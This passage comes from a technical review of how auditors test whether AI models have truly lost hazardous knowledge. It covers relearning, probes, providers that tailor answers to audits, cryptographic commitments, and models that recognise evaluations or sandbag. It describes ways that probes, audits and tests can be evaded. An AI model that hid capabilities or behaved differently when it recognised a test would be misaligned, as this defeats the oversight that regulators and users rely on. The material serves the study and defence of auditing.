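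Some newer methods do better in their developers' own experiments. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares one with NPO on Zephyr-7B. After NPO, the model scored 26 percent on biosecurity, and a little further training raised that to 51 percent. The version treated with the new method stayed at 26 percent after the same training. In another test, a small set of examples raised the NPO version's score to 63 percent, close to the 65.5 percent that *The WMDP Benchmark* reported for the untouched model. The new method's result is encouraging but covers only one model and one subject. The Llama-3-8B-Instruct results also suggest that a method can look durable under some training settings and fail under others.

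Comparing methods by the number of points regained can mislead, because the models start from different scores. A model that rises from 26 to 46 percent regains more points than one that rises from 36 to 50 percent, but ends with a lower score. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares versions with nearly the same score after unlearning. Among these, its added technique consistently lowered accuracy after relearning, which narrowed but did not close the gap between the scores before and after relearning.

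### Rewording and compression

Knowledge can also return without any training on the subject. In *Position*, Yoon and colleagues collect earlier studies in which rewording a question, asking it in another language or compressing the model was enough to recover the knowledge. These methods matter more than relearning to an auditor who can only query the model, because any customer can reword a question and a provider may compress a model after its audit.

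A model that answers the original question wrongly may still answer a slightly altered version correctly, and an auditor who tests only the original can miss this even with an ideal reference model. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) compared unlearned image classifiers with ones retrained without the forgotten photographs. Sometimes the two agreed on a forgotten photograph, but only the unlearned classifier still recognised a copy altered too slightly for a person to notice. This happened with over 7 percent of the forgotten images on CIFAR-10. The paper also offers a proof that such disagreements are inevitable, but the proof assumes that the two classifiers already disagree on at least half of all possible inputs, so the experiment is the better evidence.

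For a language model, the closest equivalent to the alterations Hsu and colleagues used is rewording the questions. The analogy is loose because they searched for alterations that would expose a difference, while an auditor who picks one of several wordings at random may miss the most revealing one.

### Models trained on filtered data

If unlearning mostly makes knowledge hard to reach, further training should affect an unlearned model differently from one that never had the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. The model trained on unfiltered data scored about 50 percent on WMDP's biosecurity questions. Those trained on filtered data scored much lower and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, whereas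 earlier safeguards added after training had typically failed within several hundred steps.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* also found an advantage for filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as much medical text to recover as a model unlearned with RMU. A model trained on data with individual medical words and phrases removed needed 13 times as much as the RMU model. The gap widened as models grew.

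A third experiment makes filtering look much weaker. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which also used medicine, measured how much medical text a filtered model had to be trained on before it could predict new medical text as well as an unfiltered model. It compared filtering alone with its own method, which filters the data and also, at regular intervals throughout training, updates the model to get worse at predicting medical text. The table below gives the results for the largest models, which have about 1 billion parameters. The last column assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio used in the experiment.

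| Treatment | Medical text needed to catch up (tokens) | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out medical documents | 100,000 | 0.0005% |
| Filtering, then RMU | 150,000 | 0.0007% |
| Filtering out medical words and phrases | 230,000 | 0.001% |
| Filtering plus suppression during training | 2,090,000 | 0.01% |

A hundred thousand tokens is only about the length of a novel, so the ignorance is not very durable. RMU also outperforms document filtering alone here, but only because Glarou and Jaggi applied it on top of filtering.

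The different measures probably explain much of the conflict with *Deep Ignorance*. A model can get better at predicting medical abstracts by picking up their vocabulary and layout, without learning the facts that an exam tests. Glarou and Jaggi's measure may therefore understate how long factual ignorance lasts. Their models were also far smaller and were trained on far less text. But nobody has shown that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* carries over to models as large as the ones companies now sell.

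Another limit of filtering, which an ordinary customer can encounter, is that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use hazardous information given to them, for example through a search tool. A provider could honestly certify that a model had never learned virology and then connect it to a library of virology papers.

### The concealed-information test

Researchers can read a model's activations, without changing the model, to investigate whether it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones even when it answers incorrectly. Relearning experiments do not settle this question, and the further training they involve changes the model under study.

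Dingeto adapted a method that police examiners use on suspects. The examiner lists the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones, such as four possible murder weapons, and checks whether the suspect's body reacts more strongly to one of them. An innocent person has no reason to react more to the real weapon. The version for language models uses the options of a multiple-choice question as the items and treats the model's activation at the end of each option, a long list of numbers, as the reaction.

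The tester begins with questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each one, the tester subtracts the average activation at the wrong options from the activation at the right option. This is the item contrast. Averaging it over the questions gives a direction w that points from "wrong" towards "right":

w = average of (activation at the right option − mean activation at the wrong options)

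For a new question, the tester multiplies each option's activation by w, number by number, and adds up the products. The option with the highest total counts as the one the model recognises. Suppose the totals for A, B, C and D are 0.2, 0.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and the model answers A. It appears to recognise C, and the difference of 1.2 between C and A suggests it is withholding the answer. If all four totals were close, the model probably wouldn't know the answer.

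Dingeto tried this on eight models from five families, after instructing them to give answers they knew were wrong. The test identified the concealed answer 70 to 87 percent of the time. On questions the models didn't know, it identified the right option 28 to 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The direction also seems to affect how the model answers. Adding it to the activations at a wrong option made one model choose that option 19 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for random directions.

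Unlearned models looked quite different from concealing ones. On Gemma-2-9B, recognition of the right answers fell from 85 percent before RMU to 39 percent after, about the same as for questions the model had never known. Results on two other models were similar, although on Zephyr-7B the test still found the right answer in about half the cases. Unlearning cybersecurity alone lowered recognition in that subject to the level for questions the model had never known, but it also lowered recognition in biology from 91 to 68 percent.

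These results seem to contradict the relearning experiments, where models unlearned with RMU regained their scores. The models differ, but a simpler explanation is that RMU disrupts the activations that Dingeto reads. The test can distinguish a model that withholds the answer from one that doesn't currently recognise it, but the second model's weights may still contain most of what it would need to recognise the answer again. Dingeto accepts this and doesn't claim that an "erased" model can't relearn.

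Its main stated limit is that it holds only for models not trained to evade it. In one model with such training, the reading fell to the unknown level while the capability remained. Detecting deliberate underperformance is hard in general. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that auditors in a UK AI Security Institute exercise classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could also train the models.

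### How much information is left

Dingeto's test gives a result for each question, while *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* measures how much a model's activations still reveal about the forgotten data. The paper studies privacy and uses TOFU's data about invented authors, so it doesn't show how much hazardous knowledge a model keeps.

The researchers ask whether an observer could tell from the activations that a passage belongs to the forgotten set. The answer is yes or no, so the activations can carry at most one bit of information about it. They train one simple classifier on the original model's activations and another on the unlearned model's, and require the two to agree. What both can still tell is the residual knowledge. What only the original model's activations reveal is the unlearned knowledge. The two parts should add up to everything the original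 activations revealed:

information in the original = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

The results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in bits, were as follows.

| Method | Unlearned knowledge | Residual knowledge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
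| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained without the data | – | 0.002 | – |

Across three model families, residual knowledge ranged from 0.07 to 0.45 bits after unlearning and from 0.002 to 0.003 bits after retraining. Even RMU, the best unlearning method, left dozens of times as much as retraining did. The researchers also tended to recover more of the forgotten data from models with more residual knowledge, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 for recovery by further training.

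The sums in the last column should all be equal, because every method started from the same original model, but they range from 0.63 to 0.89. The estimates must therefore be rough, and small differences between methods deserve little weight. The large gap between every unlearned model and the retrained one is harder to dismiss.

The measure also gives only a lower bound on the information that remains. A high reading shows that information remains, but a low reading could mean that the classifiers missed some. The paper suggests that a reading near zero might serve as a certificate of unlearning, but a lower bound can't support that on its own.

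### Traces of memorised text

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) looked for traces of passages, such as software licences, that a model had memorised word for word. They paired each passage with an unmemorised paraphrase in the same style. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to tell the two apart on all the pairs but one, and tested it on the remaining pair. If the probe succeeds on that pair, it must be detecting something that memorised passages have in common, because the pair was not in its training data.

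The control measured how well a probe could separate two paraphrases when the model had memorised neither. The probe for memorised text beat this control by 19 to 35 percentage points, on average across layers, in three models with up to 7 billion parameters.

They then applied five published unlearning methods to a very small model that had memorised one sentence. Four of the methods stopped it from reciting the sentence, but the probe still identified the memorised text perfectly after all five. In another experiment, they trained a model that had memorised a text to imitate one that never had. It stopped reciting the text and would have passed a test of its outputs, but the probe scored 92 percent on it, compared with at most 66 percent on the model it was imitating.

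The traces are weaker evidence of usable knowledge than this suggests. When Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from one layer, the model still recited the text almost as before, so the signal the probe reads isn't what produces the recitation. A network with random weights, which can't have memorised anything, also showed a gap of 19 points, compared with 32 for the trained version. On Pythia-70M, the smallest pretrained model, the probe read 86 to 93 percent after four unlearning methods, but the best reading over several layers can reach 93 percent by chance even with the labels shuffled.

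The most useful lesson for auditors is that probe accuracy below chance can mean the information is still present. After Rupa and Andy applied their own suppression method to Pythia-70M, a new probe at the deepest layer misclassified every held-out passage. An auditor who saw 0 percent accuracy might certify complete erasure, although reversing the probe's answers would give 100 percent. A probe that detects no information should score near 50 percent, so auditors have to score the answers both as given and reversed, and compare the result with one from shuffled labels.

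### Two meanings of "removed"

Whether these models have "lost" their knowledge depends partly on the definition. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back while the weights are unchanged. Yoon and colleagues use a stricter standard, which requires the model to match a retrained one. A model unlearned with RMU could meet Dingeto's standard but fail the stricter one.

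The looser definition suits hazardous knowledge because it needs no list of the records to be forgotten, and it matches what a customer can do. Its weakness is that it requires that no prompt recover the knowledge, and testers can only try some prompts. A better prompt may later recover knowledge they had reported as erased.

The stricter definition would be hard to verify even with a retrained model. Xu and colleagues point out that exact unlearning requires whole distributions of trained models to be equal, and agreement on a finite set of prompts doesn't establish that. Even a model that unlearned perfectly could be unsafe, since it may keep any capability that a retrained model would also have, as Yoon and colleagues accept. The definition was designed for people who want their records deleted, which is different from what a regulator worried about weapons needs.

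| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The service rarely reveals the knowledge | A random sample of questions put to the service |
| Prompting can't bring the knowledge out of the model | A broad search for prompts, with the provider's filters off |
| The knowledge stays away under a stated amount of further training | The weights, many training runs, and tests of general ability |
| The model matches one that never saw the data | The training data and retrained models |

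A query-only certificate can support the first claim for a model behind an interface if the auditor's questions and conditions match ordinary use. The relearning results don't undermine the certificate as long as customers can't change the weights. But some providers let customers train a private copy of a model on their own data, and those customers could repeat what the researchers did. The certificate should therefore either exclude private copies or require separate tests of them.

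The conditions behind the first claim no longer hold once the weights are published or stolen, and the developer can't recall the copies. A regulator would need the third claim, stated for a specific amount of training, much as *Deep Ignorance* states its result for 300 million tokens. Even the third claim wouldn't cover every use of the weights, because none of the defences in *Deep Ignorance* held when the researchers combined further training with documents supplied in the prompt.

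## Experiments on audits of providers that may tailor answers

An outside auditor sees only the answers the provider sends back, and the provider may treat the auditor differently from other customers. It might recognise the auditor's account from the name on the invoice and route its queries to a safer model or a stricter filter than the public gets.

A provider that tailors its answers to an audit raises the consumer's risk, as does a model that recognises the audit, but the remedies differ. A model can react only to what reaches it in the conversation, so more realistic questions may stop it from recognising a test. A company also sees the account, the payment and the contract, and regulators often have to announce an audit in advance, so the company can recognise an audit however the questions are worded.

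*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Regulators in Japan were searching Meta's public advert library for scams. Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names they used, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam adverts it found. The regulators' searches then found fewer scams, and Meta avoided the cost of checking advertisers systematically.

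Most experiments on defences involve fairness audits of classifiers, programs that make a yes-or-no decision such as whether to approve a loan. The auditor compares the share of favourable decisions in two groups, and the provider fails if the gap is too wide. None of the experiments tested a model that had supposedly lost hazardous knowledge. Their arithmetic applies to any list of answers, but a provider hiding hazardous knowledge only has a reason to change answers that reveal it, whereas hiding unfairness may require changing decisions in either direction.

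### Hidden check questions

A few altered answers can change the result of a fairness audit. With 200 people in each of two groups, altering one answer moves that group's rate by half a percentage point, so altering two of the 400 answers can hide a one-point gap.

The auditor can respond by mixing in k check questions to which it already knows the service's true answers, perhaps because it asked them earlier through an ordinary account. A single mismatch exposes the provider. Suppose the provider alters m of the n answers. If it can't tell which questions are checks, it alters any given check with probability m/n. It may recognise some of them, so let q be the probability that a check goes unrecognised. Each check then exposes the provider with probability qm/n, and all k checks miss with probability (1 − qm/n)ᵏ. This gives

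chance of catching the provider = 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

With two altered answers among 400 and q = 0.8, each check has a 0.004 probability of catching the provider. Fifty checks catch it with probability 1 − 0.996⁵⁰, or about 18 percent. Reaching 95 percent would take about 750 checks, but the audit has only 400 questions. If the provider had altered 40 answers, fifty checks would catch it over 98 percent of the time.

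In a hazard audit, a check is useful only if its true answer is a leak. A provider hiding leaks would leave clean answers alone, so even a thousand checks with clean answers would not expose it. If the provider replaces every leak, any known leak that it doesn't recognise as a check exposes it. Checking with two known leaks catches the provider 96 percent of the time when q, the chance that a check goes unrecognised, is 0.8.

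Leaks are hard to find. At a leak rate of 1 percent, an auditor using ordinary accounts would need about 200 questions on average to find two, and those questions would already be a sample of the public service. The auditor might do better to run the whole audit through those accounts. Unlike a count of leaks, though, known leaks can show that the provider treats the auditor differently.

A mismatch between answers in the audit and in ordinary use may also be due to chance, because the model's answers vary. If the model leaks hazardous information in 80 percent of repeated tries at a question in ordinary use, one clean answer in the audit is weak evidence of tailoring. Five clean answers in a row to that question would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 audits.

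### Knowing what honest answers look like

Even without known answers, an auditor may know roughly what honest answers should look like. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) base a test on this knowledge in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. The auditor collects correctly labeled cases and keeps them private. The auditor then sets a threshold at the number of mistakes a competent model would be expected to make, estimated, for example, by training several models and using the most accurate one. If the provider's answers look fair but contain more mistakes than the threshold, the auditor suspects tampering, because changing decisions to close a gap between groups tends to make some of them wrong.

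The auditor's private knowledge has to stay secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if some set of answers can look both fair and honest, the test gives no protection against a provider that knows what the auditor expects. A public benchmark therefore can't serve as the private knowledge.

They simulated audits of models that predicted employment from census data or judged attributes of celebrities from photographs. Altered answers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers then applied the threshold and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases. The gap that could go undetected shrank to zero in only one of the four settings they plotted, judging whether a celebrity was smiling. That task is easy, so competent models make similar numbers of mistakes and the auditor can set a tight threshold. On harder tasks, the number of mistakes varies more among honest models,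 which leaves room for altered answers.

The method is poorly suited to auditing for hazardous knowledge. In the paper's theory, the auditor cannot detect tampering if its own labels already meet the fairness standard, because the altered answers then move closer to what it expects. An auditor checking for hazardous knowledge is in much the same position, because an honest developer's model should give answers that show no such knowledge.

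### The oblivious protocol

Another defence hides which answers the auditor will read. Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol with four steps:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set of questions.
2. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a digest, a short code that fixes the table of answers without revealing it.
3. The auditor draws a random sample from the set and retrieves only those answers, using a technique called private information retrieval.
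4. The auditor calculates the result from the sample, which can include check questions.

In the third step, the auditor sends an encrypted request for one entry. The provider's computer combines the request with the whole table and returns an encrypted result that only the auditor can read. Since the calculation uses every entry, the provider can't tell which one the auditor wanted. The auditor uses the digest to confirm that the answer came from the original table. The online part of a retrieval took 28 milliseconds for a 128-mebibyte table, which is large enough for 30,000 answers of 2,000 characters each.

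The researchers compared this protocol with an ordinary audit on data about criminal reoffending (COMPAS), credit-card defaults and hate speech. In each case, the provider wanted to hide half of its fairness gap, and the auditor had 50 check questions.

| Data and groups compared | Altered answers, ordinary audit | Chance of detection | Altered answers, oblivious protocol | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
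| COMPAS, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 68% | 156 of 2,778 | 90% |
| COMPAS, by gender | 20 of 1,389 | 44% | 79 of 2,778 | 68% |
| Credit-card defaults, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 20% | 152 of 13,500 | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 1.5% | 26 of 36,450 | 2.8% |

These detection chances come from the check-question formula, with q at about 0.8, not from simulated attempts at deception. They probably overstate the benefit because, in every row, the provider removes half the gap in the ordinary audit but the whole gap under the protocol, which doubles the share of altered answers. The paper's theorem gives a sufficient number of alterations but doesn't show that fewer would fail. Allowing for ordinary sampling error, the chance of detection in the first row could be closer to 75 percent than 90.

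Hiding the sample would help less in a hazard audit. The provider knows the whole candidate set, so it could search all 30,000 answers for leaks and replace them before committing to the table. The protocol would then depend entirely on the known leaks among the questions, which might be harder to recognise because a handful stands out less among 30,000 questions than among 628. Godinot and colleagues mention a stronger alternative, in which the provider runs the model on encrypted questions without seeing them, but the extra computing makes it hard to use in practice.

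### Models that can fit any pattern

A provider could also answer the audit honestly and change the model afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, asked how much the fairness gap could change if the new model gave the same answers to the audited questions.

The gap can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of width 2. If a model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, its answer about one person reveals nothing about its answer for another. The audit therefore fixes only the answers it has seen. After the auditor has asked about a tenth of each group, the range of possible gaps still has width

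2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8

The result depends on how many people in each group the auditor asked about, not on which ones, so no way of choosing questions can beat random sampling. The paper extends this to models that can fit almost any pattern, but for those models it proves only a minimum width for the remaining range.

In experiments on three data sets, the researchers audited a tenth of the data and tried 500 settings across four kinds of model. Simple models left little room for change on the two larger data sets, and that room generally grew as models became more flexible. They didn't test language models, which are far more flexible than any of these.

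This limits how long a hazard auditor's certificate can last. A random sample of 628 questions still measures the leak rate on the day of the test, but no choice of questions can guarantee how a later version will behave, so detecting a changed version takes further testing.

### How much access a detector needs

The auditor might instead try to detect tampering in the answers themselves. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this on 1,500 small classifiers. A simulated developer sometimes reported a classifier's response to an input other than the auditor's. The researchers trained a detector to tell, from a single query and its reported response, whether the classifier had given that response to that query.

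Detectors were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a manipulated response a higher suspicion score than an honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Detectors given only the classifier's yes-or-no decisions scored about 0.50, even with 1,400 queries to each classifier and the largest detector. Adding the numerical score behind each decision raised AUROC by 0.08 on average. The classifier's last hidden layer, the final set of internal values before the output, added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer added 0.05.

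Even full access raised the average to only about 0.69, although that average includes very small detectors and tiny samples. Beyond about 100 queries to each classifier, more data made little difference. Audits without internal access failed partly because of the experiment's design, since the developer always chose a plausible response and a yes-or-no answer doesn't reveal which input produced it. Written answers contain more information, so the result may be too pessimistic for language models.

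The same study found the opposite when the task was to estimate the fairness gap itself. With a reasonably large detector, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. An auditor can therefore use more queries to make up for limited access when measuring how often something happens, but extra queries may not help show that the answers are genuine.

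Goyal and colleagues also tested lie detection in four open-weights language models, though this concerns the model's honesty, not the company's. After training on 3,000 transcripts, detectors without access to any hidden layer reached an average AUROC of 0.90, and access to one hidden layer raised this to 0.98. The detectors had learned from models instructed to deceive. With full access, they averaged 0.99 on this familiar kind of lie but only 0.67 on new kinds. In one of the new kinds, which closely resembles our problem, a model denies knowing an answer when a user states a harmful purpose. An auditor shouldn't assume that a detector trained on other lies will catch this one.

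### Proof that the certified model is in use

Cryptography could tie each answer to one fixed model. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but it would no longer match if the weights changed. The provider then sends a zero-knowledge proof with every answer. The proof shows that the committed weights produced that answer to that question, and reveals nothing else about them. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment. If users' software does the same, the provider can't serve the certified model to the auditor and a different one to the public.

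Researchers have built related proofs for the fair training of decision trees, for audits that reveal neither the model nor its data, and for fairness on the data a deployed service receives. These methods need the provider's cooperation and can add a lot of computation, as Godinot and colleagues (2026) note. Auditors can also use secure hardware to check which model is running, but they then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

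A certificate can be misleading even when its cryptographic proof is valid. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) obtained a certificate that a model was over 99 percent accurate on the audit set, although it scored under 30 percent on fresh samples from the same distribution. They could do this without breaking the cryptography because most existing schemes certify behaviour only on a fixed set of examples, and a provider that controls the training can produce a model that behaves differently on other inputs. The paper defines stricter security requirements and gives a general protocol, with a proof that it meets them.

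An auditor can avoid relying on a fixed set of questions by drawing new ones after the provider has committed to the model. The (628, 2) plan then has its usual consumer's risk of 5 percent, as long as the model doesn't recognise that it is being audited. Cryptography can't rule that out, because a proof shows only that the model gave the answer, not that it would answer an ordinary user the same way. The commitment must also cover the provider's filters and hidden instructions, which can change the answers while the weights stay the same.

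### Inspections and fines

Whether a provider cheats also depends on what it stands to gain and lose. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an auditor and a company that must delete people's personal data from its model. The company chooses how thoroughly to unlearn the data, and the auditor chooses how many inspections to make.

The model describes thoroughness by ε, the tolerance used earlier to compare unlearned and retrained models. At ε = 0, the data's influence is completely gone. More thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate, at a cost of A/ε, where A grows with the share of data to be deleted. The auditor makes m independent inspections, and the company fails if any one of them detects a problem:

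chance of failing = 1 − e^(−mε)

A company that fails the audit pays a fine and must unlearn to a required level. The company therefore chooses the ε that best balances accuracy against expected penalties.

Suppose A is 1, the required level is 0.5, and the auditor starts with one inspection and a fine of 1, measured in the same units as the accuracy cost. The paper's formula gives the company's best ε as the auditor increases either the number of inspections or the fine.

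| Inspections or fine, compared with the start | ε with more inspections | ε with a higher fine |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Twice | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Four times | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Eight times | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Both measures make the company unlearn more thoroughly, but each further increase has less effect, because each reduction in ε lowers accuracy by more than the last. The example also shows that, as with the zero-failure sampling plan, much of the penalty falls on companies that did what the regulator asked. A company exactly at the required level of 0.5 would fail at least one of four inspections 86 percent of the time.

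The game also gives the auditor's best number of inspections. If a fine is worth 20 times the cost of an inspection, the auditor should make an average of 4.6 inspections when ε is 0.5 but 1.8 when ε is 2, because the poorer unlearning at higher ε is easier to detect. Lin and colleagues conclude that an auditor may do best to inspect less as deletion requests increase and companies unlearn less thoroughly. This is partly because their auditor counts fines as income. The conclusion would be a poor guide for a regulator worried about weapons, since the harm from a missed failure could far outweigh the cost of any inspection.

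Penalties also have to be larger when detection is less likely. If the auditor catches tampering 90 percent of the time, a fine slightly above 1.1 times the provider's gain makes cheating unprofitable on average. At the 2.8 percent detection rate in the hate-speech example, the fine would have to be about 36 times the gain.

Lin and colleagues also prove that an auditor does better by announcing the number of inspections in advance, because the company can then take that number into account when deciding how thoroughly to unlearn. In their simulations, announced inspections raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549 percent over an existing method and the company's by up to 75 percent. The first figure is hard to interpret without knowing how small the original payoff was. The auditor can still keep the questions and accounts secret, so announcing the number of inspections is compatible with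 the other defences.

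## Evidence from deployed models and published evaluations

Few published evaluations of deployed models include enough information to calculate either of the two error risks. Kaur reviewed nine disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dating from 2023 to May 2025. None of them reported how similar the answers to related questions were, and the only result with exact counts was for Claude 2, where 4 of 328 prompts were flagged.

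The 95 percent interval for the Claude 2 figure is 0.33 to 3.09 percent, so a regulator with a 1 percent limit couldn't tell from the figure whether the model exceeded it. Research papers often don't account for this kind of uncertainty either. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

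### What eight public test suites can show

Kaur also calculated what eight widely used suites could show if developers reported their results in full. Suppose a developer claims that a new model halves the rate of harmful answers, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The power of a test is the probability that it detects such a difference when the difference is real. The table gives the power of four of the suites, and the probability that a model with a given harm rate produces no harmful answers.

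| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a halving from 1% | No harmful answers at a rate of 1% | No harmful answers at a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | under 0.1% | 12.2% |

The power is low because the expected counts are small. With 520 prompts, the old model should give about five harmful answers and the new one two or three, and random variation could easily hide or reverse this difference. A test with 80 percent power would need about 3,679 prompts per model.

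Certifying that one model is below a limit is easier than comparing two models. Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a rate of 1 percent with a clean result, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1 percent.

These figures account for the size of the suites but not their quality. Kaur assumed the harm rates and treated the prompts as independent, which makes suites written from templates look better than they are. Two of the suites in the table wouldn't reveal harmful answers at any size, because XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and measure unnecessary refusals, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test.

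### Whether models can tell

A large test is still weak evidence if the model recognises it and withholds answers that an ordinary user would get. Researchers have measured whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use when asked, and whether it mentions being tested unprompted. They have much less often measured whether it then behaves differently.

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used two methods to measure how well models can tell tests from ordinary use. They either showed a model two transcripts and asked which was more likely to be a test, or loaded a single transcript into the model's context and asked whether the conversation so far had been a test. The ordinary transcripts came from the institute's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. When the researchers recreated ordinary tasks in their improved test environment, most models picked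 out the test less than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. The best model, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 percent of the time.

The researchers also searched the models' answers and visible reasoning for unprompted remarks about being tested, this time in scenarios that gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research. Opus 4.5 Preview made such remarks in 12.7 percent of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1 percent with it, compared with 26.5 and 36.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 made none, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, so they may have missed signs that it recognized the tests. A remark also doesn't show that the model acted on the suspicion. Models often raised the possibility of a test and later reasoned as if the situation were real.

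The testing software in this study could rewind a conversation when the model became suspicious and try another approach. Counting only the last attempt would make the tests look more convincing than they were, so the researchers also recorded results for any attempt and the average over all attempts. For the same reason, an auditor who rewords a question after a suspicious answer must also count the first answer.

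OpenAI had real customer conversations for comparison. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) applied three measures to GPT-5.2. For the first, a separate copy of the model classified each transcript as a test or ordinary use. The other two measures were remarks about being in an alignment test (a test of whether the model misbehaves) and "metagaming", or reasoning about how the model is overseen.

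| Measure | Handcrafted tests | Ordinary ChatGPT traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Mentions being in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasons about its oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The researchers found no remarks about alignment testing in the tests of mathematics, programming and other capabilities, although the separate copy recognised nearly all of those as tests too. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model hasn't recognised a test just because it doesn't mention being tested. The copy seemed to rely on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py, and a hazard audit made of four-option questions would look much the same.

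### What these rates leave out

None of these tests concerned hazardous knowledge, and none of the rates can be used as the recognition rate *w* in the earlier formulas. That rate is the fraction of questions, among those the model would otherwise have answered dangerously, that it recognises as tests and then withholds answers to. GPT-5.2's near-perfect score shows how well a copy can detect tests when told to look for them. The model could have recognised every test and still answered as usual.

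Williams and colleagues had a monitor judge whether awareness had influenced the model's decisions. The monitor found such influence more often in alignment tests than in conversations based on real traffic. Of these measurements, this one comes closest to *w*, but it relies on the model's written reasoning and covers misbehaviour rather than concealed knowledge.

An auditor could measure *w* more directly by asking a positive control the same kinds of hazard questions in a test-like setting and a realistic one, then comparing the leak rates. Suppose the control leaks on half the questions in the realistic setting. If it withholds on half of those in the test-like setting (*w* = 50 percent), its leak rate falls to 25 percent, and fewer than 50 questions in each setting would be enough to detect the drop with 80 percent power. If *w* is only 10 percent, the leak rate falls to 45 percent, and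 detecting the drop takes about 1,230 questions in each setting. The result would apply to the audited model only if the two models recognise tests about equally well and react in the same way.

### More realistic audits

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make tests harder to recognise. They worked with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and tests another. Their main measure, the realism win rate, is how often a copy of the tested model ranks a test transcript as more realistic than one from real use. Tests indistinguishable from real use would score 50 percent.

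The first technique, critique refinement, improves every message before the tested model receives it. The model playing the user drafts four versions of its next message, and a copy of the tested model criticises each one for anything that looks like a test. After two rounds of revision, the copy picks the most realistic draft.

| Tested model | Win rate of ordinary Petri tests | Win rate with critique refinement |
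|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The second technique runs the tested model inside a programming assistant's real software, so that its instructions and tools match those in actual use. On programming tests, this raised GPT-5.5's win rate from 0.1 to 3 percent, and adding critique refinement raised it to 9 percent. Even with these improvements, every model recognised most of the tests.

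Ahlqvist and colleagues started tests from the first messages of 50 real programming sessions, much as the UK institute had done with recreated everyday tasks. Neither technique alone brought the win rate to 20 percent on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, which looks worse than the UK institute's results. The newer models may be better at spotting tests, but the two studies also used different software and asked the judge different questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether that is the reason.

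Ahlqvist and colleagues treat a model's unprompted remarks about being tested as a lower bound on its awareness, since a model can notice a test and say nothing. They think its ability to identify a test when asked is probably closer to an upper bound. The range between the two is wide. GPT-5.5 made almost no unprompted remarks in ordinary Petri tests, but it ranked the test as less realistic 99 percent of the time.

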